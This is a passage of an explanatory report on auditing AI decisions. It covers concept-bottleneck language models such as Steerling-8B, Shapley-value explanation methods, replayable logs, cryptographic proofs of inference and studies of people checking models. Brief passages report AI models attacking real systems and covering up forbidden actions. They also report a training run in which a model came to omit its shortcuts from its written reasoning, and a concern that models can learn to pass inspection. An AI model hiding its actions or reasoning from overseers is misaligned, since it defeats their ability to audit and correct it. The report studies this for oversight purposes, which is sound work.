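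The labels vary in quality. A language model rated how well they fit passages that the labeling model had not seen, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text). The average was 2.94, just below 3 ("moderately present").

A bigger limit for audits is that nearly all of the library's entries are topics rather than reasons for a decision. "Consumer lending" would be active both in a letter granting a loan and in one refusing it. An auditor would want a concept such as "debts exceed 40% of income", which a library of topics is unlikely to contain. Madsen and colleagues call the fixed library a first attempt and expect later ones to grow and adapt.

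### What people were asked to judge

Language models chose and named the concepts, so the names might sound sensible without meaning much to people. To test this, the researchers gave people lists of words typical of a concept, without its name. They ranked the words by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "goalkeeper" appears in 2% of passages labeled "football" but in only 0.01% of all passages, its lift is 200.

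In the first phase, nine people read word lists for 100 concepts, suggested names for the concepts and rated whether each list formed a recognisable idea. Of their ratings, 55% were "recognisable", 17% were "incoherent or noisy" and the rest were in between. In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fit the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing the source of each name. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. Atlas's name beat a human one in about 62% of direct comparisons.

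This is decent evidence that a language model can name a group of related words at least as well as a person working from the same list. But nobody in the study saw anything that Steerling had computed. The word lists came from labeled text, so the results would have been the same if Guide Labs had never trained Steerling. The study also covered names for only 34 of more than 33,000 concepts.

### Whether the concepts do the work

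A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised a more basic objection soon after the release. Guide Labs trained the model to match concept labels and then used the same concepts to explain it. Training a model on the signal people use to inspect it can teach it to pass inspection, so the model might look interpretable even if its named concepts have no effect on what it does.

The objection, taken literally, is wrong about the last step, because each concept is part of the sum that produces the score. Removing "financial risk" in the example would lower the score for "declined" by 0.8. Leakage is a harder problem, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The sum would still be exact in that case, but the concept's name would describe only part of the information it carries.

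Their best evidence that the names fit the concepts comes from the tokens each concept makes more likely. A language model compared each concept's top tokens with its name and rated the match from 1 to 5, where 3 means that many tokens are off-topic and 4 means that only a few are. Steerling averaged 3.73 after its main training, which did not directly reward such a match. The names are therefore far from arbitrary, but many fit only loosely.

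Another trial supports the objection. During training, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept activity with the labels, so that the last step couldn't come to depend on hidden signals. In the trial, the researchers phased out this substitution early. The model did just as well on the accuracy tests, but its name-matching score stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 for a model that kept the substitution half of the time. Accuracy tests alone would not have revealed this difference. Steerling kept its score when the company phased out the substitution in a final stage of training.

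Madsen and colleagues report an error of 0.002 for recognising named concepts in text, but a program that ignored the text could do almost as well. In their tests, the labeling model gave each passage about 8 of the 33,732 labels, so a program that gave every label the same chance, 8 in 33,732, would have an error of about 0.0023. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reported in February is much better evidence that the model recognises its concepts.

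The researchers also tested steering, adding a concept's direction to the hidden states to push the text towards that concept. A language model scored the results for 72 concepts from 0 to 2. After the main training, steering brought out the concept slightly more strongly than describing it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts didn't become active at any steering strength the researchers tried.

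Guide Labs then trained the model to activate a concept whenever its direction was added and to write words associated with it. The final model scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for writing quality. This training gives users more control over the text, but the results are weak evidence that the model's explanations are accurate, because a model trained to respond to an added direction can do so without relying on that concept in its ordinary writing.

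### Tracing words back to inputs and training data

Steerling also estimates which words in the prompt affected an answer. Guide Labs trained it as a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked words. Because masks were common in its training, a mask is a reasonable way to represent a missing word. An ordinary language model has no such mask, and replacing a word with an arbitrary value may distort its output. However, Steerling's method adds up the effects of many small steps from the mask to the real word, and the blends in between did not appear in training. The result estimates the effect of removing the word and is less certain than the exact split into concepts.

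To find related training data, the system turns a passage of output into a list of numbers and looks up the most similar of the 11 billion training passages. The index of those passages comes from another model, so a small network first translates Steerling's numbers into the index's format. Guide Labs wrote in February that this traces an output to the training data that "drove" it. The later paper makes the weaker claim that the search finds similar passages and doesn't estimate what the model would have written without them. If Steerling wrote something false about a bank, the search might find an article with the same error, but an auditor couldn't conclude that the article caused Steerling's error.

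### Whether the cost grows with size

A small drop in accuracy might be acceptable in an 8-billion-parameter model, but not if the drop kept growing as models got larger. To test whether it would, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models on the same data. One used the usual autoregressive design, which predicts each token from the ones before it, and another used Steerling's diffusion design. The other two were these same designs with the concept layer added. For each family, the researchers trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss at each budget. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

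| Design | Fall in loss for ten times the compute | With the concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion | 11% | 15% |

These percentages follow from the published curves. The models with concepts improved somewhat faster than those without, although Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the paper under the same title, describes them as having "the same slope and a small constant gap". The paper attributes the faster improvement to the smallest models, where the concept layer makes up as much as 89% of the parameters and wastes much of their capacity. The concept layer made the models in this experiment perform worse, but the gap didn't grow.

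The paper describes the experiment as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only from 10¹⁹ to about 10²⁰ operations. Steerling took 7.6 × 10²², several hundred times more, and the paper doesn't compare it with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer. The claim of a small, fixed penalty is therefore an extrapolation at Steerling's size, and even more so for larger models.

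The researchers used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, fairly close to the actual 2.72. A simpler formula would have predicted 2.25. Such predictions help a company plan a larger model with concepts, but they don't show how much better the same model would have been without the concepts.

The paper's four measures of interpretability all improved with compute: recognising concepts, keeping named and discovered concepts separate, relying on concepts instead of the remainder, and matching concepts to suitable words. This is evidence against the common expectation that bigger models must be harder to interpret, at least for the last step. But later training can undo some of the gain. When Guide Labs taught Steerling to follow instructions, its score for overlap between named and discovered concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 (lower is better).

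### Steerling against other models

The paper's main result is that Steerling scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The table shows average scores on seven tests for the base models and six for the versions that follow instructions.

| Model | Compute (Steerling = 1) | Base model | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
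| LLaMA 2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Steerling scores 6 points, or 11%, below the 57.8 average of the other base models. It beats the two weakest and trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. Among the instruction versions, it is 26% below the average. Guide Labs says that Steerling is ahead of models trained with comparable compute. That is true of LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, which is the closest match in design because it is also a diffusion model. LLaDA leads by 10 points as a base model and by 21 after instruction training.

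Even that lead doesn't show how much the concept layer reduces accuracy, because the two models learned from different data. Guide Labs found that it had included too little mathematics and code, and had hidden too many words late in training. A final stage with better data and fewer hidden words raised Steerling's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14% to 44%. Choices unrelated to concepts can thus change a score by more than the gaps between most of these models. The comparison does show that a model with a concept layer can be useful.

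None of the other models in the table is close to today's best. Steerling's base model solved 8% of problems on a harder mathematics test and 8.5% of tasks on HumanEval, a coding test. Much of the gap between Steerling and the strongest models must come from size and compute, so the gap doesn't refute the idea that a much larger model with concepts could do well. But a seller who claims that an interpretable language model matches the best black box can't use Steerling as proof.

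### Smaller concept lists and fewer connections

Earlier concept bottleneck language models used far fewer named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models, including CB-LLM, which has a layer of named concepts and an unnamed channel beside it. In training, a second network tries to recover the concepts from the unnamed channel, and the model learns to prevent this. This should stop the channel from duplicating the named concepts, but the channel can still carry anything the list leaves out. For one of CB-LLM's tasks, sorting news articles, the concepts were categories such as sport and business. An auditor can read through a list that short, but it would do little to explain open-ended writing. Gao and colleagues describe such side channels as trading some faithfulness to the model's structure for capability.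 Steerling's discovered concepts and remainder involve the same trade-off.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make the layers themselves readable. They forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron, a small unit that combines numbers from other units, had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This often left a small circuit that a person could follow from input to output. Steerling's computation can't be followed this way for any task.

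The sparser models were less capable. Making them larger improved the balance between capability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling has hundreds of times as many parameters. A traced circuit also covers only the task the researchers chose, so the circuit for quotation marks would not show an auditor how the model handles other text.

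### Reading ordinary models

Researchers can avoid any loss of accuracy by leaving a model unchanged and trying to interpret it after training. The only difficulty is then the audit. Many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because the same neuron often responds to apparently unrelated things. They turned to the features that sparse autoencoders produce, which are easier to name but only approximate the model's activations.

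Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are easier to read than this suggests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary open model with about 35 billion parameters. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity each time the model ran, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' contribution therefore comes from the few that are strongly active at any moment.

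The researchers then traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with values predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

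The second test is more informative, because random text is easy to tell apart from text about a neuron's usual subject. To repair the model, a description has to predict when a neuron is active and how strongly. After the repair, 27% of the repairable damage remained. The descriptions work best for strong activity, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

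Neurons have an advantage over sparse autoencoders for an auditor because they are the parts the model computes with. Descriptions of what neurons do are post-hoc explanations and can be wrong, but anyone with the model can test them by changing the neuron and watching the output. Nobody has yet turned thousands of these descriptions into an account of one decision that a person could follow from the prompt to the answer.

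For years, Anthropic's interpretability team focused mainly on that kind of complete account, breaking neural networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has made this less of a priority and moved towards research likely to help with AI safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025).

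Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior. None of this shows that full understanding is impossible. A tool that detects signs of a hidden attack in a model's internal activity can be very useful even if it doesn't explain the model's other decisions, but an applicant refused a loan would need an explanation of that particular decision.

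## Tests of explanations given while a system runs

A lender can explain a refusal only from what its system calculated or stored at the time. An EBM's score is the sum of one exact contribution per term, such as +0.55 for debt. Calculating the score therefore also produces the explanation, and the lender only has to save the contributions.

A boosted ensemble or a neural network gives a probability without any such list, so the lender has to run a second program to estimate how much each input contributed. This takes time and requires a definition of "contributed" for inputs that act together. The best-known definition is the Shapley value, from game theory.

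### How the Shapley value splits a prediction

Suppose a black box has only two inputs, debt and missed payments, and gives an applicant a 14% chance of default. The average prediction for all applicants is 6%, so the two inputs together account for the 8-percentage-point difference. The prediction is 9% with only the applicant's debt filled in and 8% with only the missed payments filled in. How much each input seems to add therefore depends on the order, with debt adding 3 points if it is filled in first and 6 if it is filled in second.

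| Order | Debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 9 − 6 = 3 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Missed payment first | 14 − 8 = 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, which *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) writes in roughly this form:

φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ [v(earlier inputs and i) − v(earlier inputs)]

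Here d is the number of inputs, v is the prediction with only the listed inputs filled in, and the sum runs over all d! orders. The values add up to 8 percentage points because every order starts at 6% and ends at 14%.

To calculate the sum exactly, a program needs v for every subset of the inputs. Each input is either in a subset or out of it, so d inputs have 2^d subsets. That is 4 subsets for two inputs, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard.

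Most models can't run with missing inputs, so someone also has to choose values for the inputs outside the subset. Suppose the model uses total debt but not monthly repayments, which are almost perfectly correlated with it. If the missing values come from randomly chosen applicants, repayments never affect the prediction, so debt gets all 8 points and repayments get none. If the values must instead fit what is already known about the applicant, debt can be inferred from repayments. The prediction then reaches 14% once either input is known, and each gets 4 points.

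Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses repayments needs the first, although it runs the model on combinations of inputs that almost no real borrower has, such as a huge debt and tiny repayments. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the second. It marks the left-out inputs as missing and uses TabPFN, a foundation model that can handle missing values, to predict from the rest.

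### Faster ways to estimate it

LIME, an older method, makes many altered versions of one case, runs the black box on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Versions closer to the original count more, by a rule that its designers chose by judgment. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that these weights don't recover Shapley values. They introduced SHAP, a family of methods that do aim at them. One of these, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of weighted sum but gives a subset with s of the d inputs filled in the weight

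(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four inputs, a subset of one or three gets 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit over all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. With twenty inputs, KernelSHAP has to work from a sample of the million subsets, so it returns estimates, and a second run with another random seed may return different ones. By default it fills in the other inputs from fixed reference rows, ignoring correlations.

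TreeSHAP, a later extension, avoids sampling when the model consists of trees. An ensemble's score is a sum of leaf values, and whether an applicant lands in a leaf depends only on the inputs tested on the path to it. A tree with three levels tests at most three inputs on each path, so each leaf needs at most eight subsets. For 500 such trees with eight leaves each, that is at most 32,000 small calculations, and the algorithm reduces the work further by sharing it between leaves. The result is exact for the ensemble's total score, given a rule for filling in missing inputs. But even an exact Shapley value only summarizes a rule that nobody has read, and an auditor can't use it to work out what would have happened with debt at 39%.

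FastSHAP trains a second neural network to estimate the Shapley values for a particular black box. Once trained, the network needs only one quick calculation per case.

ShapPFN builds the estimate into the black box itself. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, designed it as a small tabular foundation model whose score is a baseline plus one number per input:

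f(x) = base + Σ φⱼ(x)

This looks like an EBM, but each φⱼ depends on the applicant's whole row. Two people with the same debt can get different numbers for debt, so no single curve can show how debt affects the prediction. Training replaces some inputs with values from random rows and penalises the model if the average prediction for the altered rows differs from the baseline plus the numbers for the unchanged inputs.

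As with Steerling, an exact sum is a weak guarantee on its own. Without the penalty, the numbers still added up exactly to the score, but they matched KernelSHAP's values poorly, with an R² of 0.18 (1 is a perfect match). Adding the penalty raised the R² to 0.96.

The additive design did not visibly reduce accuracy. ShapPFN's average AUC on a standard collection of classification tasks was 0.848, the same as a similar small model without the additive design. TabPFN v2 scored 0.872 and is itself far behind today's best foundation models. So ShapPFN shows that fast explanations needn't reduce accuracy at a small scale, but it doesn't match the best black box.

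### Response times

Eisenberg and colleagues measured how long it takes to make and explain one prediction. All the methods in the table explain the same model, TICL³, whose final step is a linear rule fitted for each case.

| Source of the explanation | Time per case |
|---|---|
| TICL³'s own contributions | 27.0 milliseconds |
| FastSHAP | 27.2 milliseconds |
| LIME | 14.6 seconds |
| KernelSHAP | 53.7 seconds |

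FastSHAP spent most of its 27 milliseconds on the prediction itself, but it and the other learned explainers first needed 41 to 105 seconds of preparation for each data set. KernelSHAP took about as long as 2,000 ordinary predictions because it runs the model again for every subset it samples.

These times depend heavily on the model and the table. In Sena and Azevedo's tests on tables with few inputs, KernelSHAP took between 3.5 seconds and 67 minutes to explain 50 cases, while ShapPFN took at most 0.2 seconds.

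For most loans, even KernelSHAP's 54 seconds would be fast enough, since an applicant can wait a minute for the reasons. A bank approving a card payment at the till needs a faster method or has to store the case and explain it later. An auditor cares much less about speed than about whether the explanation is right.

### Tests of faithfulness

A deletion test replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest with their average values, one after another, and records how the prediction changes. If the explanation is faithful, the predicted probability should fall as the test replaces more of these inputs.

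This reasoning fails when either of two inputs is enough to produce the result. Suppose a black box predicts a 30% risk for anyone with high debt or a missed payment, and 5% for everyone else. For an applicant with both, replacing the debt with the average leaves the risk at 30%. An explanation that ranked debt first would be marked down, although debt is one of only two facts the model uses. Replacing inputs one by one can also create the same kind of implausible borrowers as KernelSHAP.

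Eisenberg and colleagues found further problems when they scored explanations by how steadily the probability fell. The shared linear part of TICL³ scored 0.61 on its own, while the full model, which is far more accurate, scored 0.53. A simple model can do well on this test because its predictions change smoothly, so the score depends partly on the model, not only on the explanation.

Different tests also favour different methods. Of ten methods, REAL-X had the best deletion score but came last on how well a simple classifier could reproduce the model's predictions from the inputs each method had picked out. A company that reports only one such score could have chosen it after seeing them all.

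Explanation methods can disagree sharply about the same black box. On one of Eisenberg and colleagues' artificial tasks, LIME scored 0.96 for finding the inputs that had generated each outcome, while KernelSHAP scored 0.56. On another task, they scored 0.52 and 0.53. These scores measure how well each method recovered the inputs that generated the data, so they don't show which one described the black box better.

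An auditor can get a firmer answer by testing the method on a model whose rule is already known. In an EBM without pair terms, the Shapley value of debt, measured in log-odds, is the applicant's score on the debt curve minus the reference applicants' average score on that curve. If those scores are +0.55 and +0.05, a method that fills in inputs from the same reference applicants should return +0.50. A method that returns +0.20 is too inaccurate to trust. The test is easy to pass, though, because this model has no interactions between inputs.

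The owner of a model can also make post-hoc explanations misreport what the model uses.

### Written reasoning as an audit record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer doesn't have to follow from that reasoning. A lender that used one to assess applications couldn't assume that the text was a reliable audit record, even though anyone can read it and it dates from the moment of the decision. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage of Google's full safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

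That model was never used in a product, so the figures don't measure how often current products leave out the real reasons for their answers. But they show that training can make the text less complete while the behaviour continues. A lender should store the written reasoning as part of the output. An auditor can then test it by changing one stated reason, such as "debt is above 40% of income", and rerunning the model from that point. If the answer stays the same however the auditor changes the text, the text was probably not the reason for it.

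### What a replayable log contains

An auditor can later check a lender's explanation of a decision only if the lender can reproduce that decision. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving which model answered a request, lists what a provider must fix in advance. The right-hand column below draws on that list.

| Item | Loan model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Every field as it stood then, including blanks | The full prompt, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents |
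| Preparation | The code that turns raw fields into inputs | The tokenizer and the templates that assemble the prompt |
| Model | The exact file, plus stored past loans if the model uses them | The weights and their number format |
| Rule | The cutoff and any override by staff | The rules for choosing each token and for stopping |
| Random seed | Needed if any step uses chance | Needed unless the model always picks the likeliest token |
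| Output | The probability, the decision and the reasons sent | The whole reply and any written reasoning |

The seed is the starting value for a program's random choices, and the same seed produces the same choices again. KernelSHAP also needs a seed. An auditor who reruns the explanation without the seed and the reference rows may get different reasons for the same refusal.

Even a complete log may not let an auditor replay a language model exactly. Computers round when they calculate with decimals, so the order of the steps can change the result. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) − 1,000 as 0, but (1,000 − 1,000) + 4 as 4. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the order of a language model's calculations can change with the software and with the number of requests the server handles at once. If rounding changes one token, every later token can change too.

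A lender could also alter the log after a complaint. To rule this out, it can regularly publish a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character. A hash of the model file lets an auditor confirm that the lender has handed over the same file as before, but not that this file produced the decision. To check that, the auditor has to rerun the model, which requires weights that many companies keep secret.

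### Proofs that the audited model ran

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular secret model produced an output without anyone else having to run it. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the company gives the example of a service that forwards users' questions and secretly substitutes a cheaper model to save money. To make such a switch detectable, the provider first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the weights W. An auditor can examine the model behind that commitment once. Each later output y then comes with a proof that

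y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's calculation, x is the prompt and r is a random seed that the provider didn't choose.

A program builds the proof by turning every step of the calculation into equations between whole numbers and encoding all the intermediate results as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a tiny share of points, so the verifier can test a randomly chosen point, and a provider that changed any number will almost certainly fail. In Solberg's system, Sable, the chance of a false step passing the test is about 1 in 10³¹. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof.

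The overhead of such proofs has fallen quickly. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it surveyed offered them, and rated the technique "Requires R&D". Anthropic released FlashProve, a zero-knowledge prototype, in November. In the table, the measurements of zkLLM, an earlier system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the figures for the other two come from Solberg.

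| System | Largest model in these measurements | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Proving is still far more expensive than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it proves, at a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That would be a lot to pay for every chat message, but a lender could easily afford it for each loan decision.

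A proof's coverage matters as much as the resources needed to produce it. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next token given the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply to a looser standard. Sable covers every token, as well as the random choices and the point where the reply stopped. But it can leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

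Both systems also prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and its outputs can differ from the original's. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The effect on ordinary test scores can be small, and two other models stayed within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But if a company reports the original's accuracy and proves the whole-number version's outputs, the accuracy figure and the audit apply to different models. To avoid this, the company has to serve the whole-number version to its customers and measure that version's accuracy.

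Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this problem by leaving the original model unchanged. It checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation and allows for rounding. If half the parts are wrong, ten random checks will miss all of them about one time in a thousand, and the system uses far more than ten because a dishonest provider could keep trying. However, the default threshold would let a provider skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is much further from practical use than FlashProve.

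Proofs about tabular data take less computation. *ZK-SR117* (2026) used them to report the gap in outcomes between groups of US mortgage applicants without revealing the applicants' data. Its 32 proofs covered 32,768 applications and took less than 4 seconds each. The reported gap was within 0.0029 of the true gap. The design calls for sampling the bank's records at random, so that the bank can't select the favourable ones.

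*ExpProof* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to explanations of confidential models. A refused applicant can then verify that the lender ran the agreed explanation method on the agreed model. If the method is LIME, however, the proof shows only that LIME produced the explanation, which may still be wrong about the model. A lender that publishes a five-leaf tree doesn't need such a proof, because applicants can follow the tree themselves.

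## Studies of people who check models

An applicant can follow every step of a five-leaf decision tree without noticing that one of its rules is wrong. Researchers test whether readable models help people catch such faults by giving people or AI systems a model whose mistakes the researchers already know, and varying how much of it is visible.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

The best-known study of this kind is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, everyone who used the model saw the same New York apartments and, for those counted in the main results, the same predicted prices. The display differed only in whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether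 its weights were visible. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

The two-input model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw these two weights were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow their model more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box followed theirs. They should have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than they were.

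The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it far too high because the two extra bathrooms added as much to the prediction as another 700 square feet would have. Anyone could work this out from the weights, yet people who saw the weights corrected the prediction less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

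In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing its weights disappeared. In the fourth, some people read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when they had no warning, but made no significant difference when they had one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people busy with the weights overlook what is odd about the apartment. They suggest hiding a model's weights until the user asks for them and flagging unusual cases automatically.

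### What each measure captures

Suppose the model predicts $1.6 million for an apartment that sold for $1.0 million. A participant guesses that the model will predict $1.4 million, sees its actual prediction, and then estimates the apartment's price at $1.3 million.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the model | 1.6 − 1.4 | $0.2 million |
| Deviation from the model | 1.6 − 1.3 | $0.3 million |
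| Error of person and model together | 1.3 − 1.0 | $0.3 million |

Someone who can closely predict a model's output knows what the model will do, which is useful, but they may not know when it is wrong. Deviating from the model's prediction is good only when the prediction is wrong, so researchers have to measure deviation separately for correct and incorrect predictions. To see whether the model changed someone's mind, they also need an estimate the person made before seeing its prediction. For example, a participant who first estimated $1.0 million, saw the model's prediction of $1.6 million and then answered $1.3 million moved halfway to the model's figure.

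The most direct way to test an auditor is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor finds it. Researchers also have to count false alarms, because an auditor who flags everything would also catch the planted fault.

The accuracy of a person working with a model is hard to interpret without the accuracy of each alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people detecting lies with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time. The paper cites a meta-analysis which found that working with AI tends to help where people are better than the AI and to hurt where the AI is better.

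*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately people predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of a GAM. Only some of the 280 participants saw the model's curves. The average error was 108.8 bikes with the curves and 115.9 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's own error was about 80. Seeing the curves also made little difference to whether people chose to use the model (64% against 60%). Letting them adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes raised that share from 51% to 74%. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the curves, which participants saw only once, before they started.

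### Teachers, estate agents and random forests

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues' *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022) reports two studies of people who knew something about the subject. In one, 168 people who worked in education saw models that predicted which students would fail. In the other, 168 people from the real estate industry saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one interpretable model (a linear model or a decision tree) and one random forest, with or without SHAP diagrams. They predicted each model's output for one student or house and named the input that had the most influence on the model overall.

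Interpretable models and black boxes did not differ significantly on either task. People were best at predicting the answers of a random forest, which was shown without SHAP in the education study and with SHAP in the housing study. They were worst at naming the most important input of a decision tree, often because they picked the test at the top or bottom of the diagram. A reader of the five-leaf loan tree could make the same mistake, since its first test is about missed payments but debt decided the applicant's case.

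Several limits of the study weaken its evidence for black boxes. Every participant received a ranking of the model's inputs by importance, so nobody faced a completely opaque model. Each person made only one yes-no prediction per model, and nobody had to find a fault. Bell and colleagues admit that the question about the most important input confused some people, because it showed a single case but was about the whole model.

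Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may often be both the most accurate models and the easiest to understand. In both studies, the best black box and the best interpretable model were about 1 percentage point apart in overall accuracy. Because schools and tax offices can act on only a quarter of cases, the researchers also measured how often each model was right about the quarter it ranked highest. For houses, XGBoost was right 85% of the time and the best interpretable model 78%, which would mean about 18 more correct choices in 250 inspections. But the participants never saw XGBoost. They saw forests, which only tied with the better of the two interpretable models on this measure, at 70% for students and 78% for houses.

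### Correcting a model's concepts

Concept bottlenecks are easier for people to check than weights, because anyone can compare "striped chest" with a photo. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that earlier studies of whether concepts improve people's decisions had only 13 to 15 lay participants per condition. Their own two studies had 705 participants, who either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

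| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The three kinds of help did not differ significantly in either study, so adding concepts to the answer had no clear overall benefit. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts judged 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is the most direct evidence in the study that a readable step helps people override a mistake, but the difference was only just statistically significant, and the sparrow study found no such difference.

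People who could change the concepts mostly left wrong ones alone. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts for sparrows and 22% for emails, and about a third of the people never changed any concept. On sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, changing concepts made no difference to how often people were right, perhaps because whether an email creates time pressure is partly a matter of opinion.

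After excluding people who never changed a concept, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The remaining participants may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion did not raise accuracy on emails.

### Why feeling informed is weak evidence

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be misleading. In the first apartment experiment, people's confidence was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale for the two-input model with visible weights than for the eight-input black box, yet they followed the two models equally closely.

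People can also give higher ratings to the less useful system. In the sparrow study, participants who changed concepts made better decisions than those who saw only the model's answer, but they agreed less strongly that the model could beat a novice. A company that measured only trust would have preferred the version without concepts.

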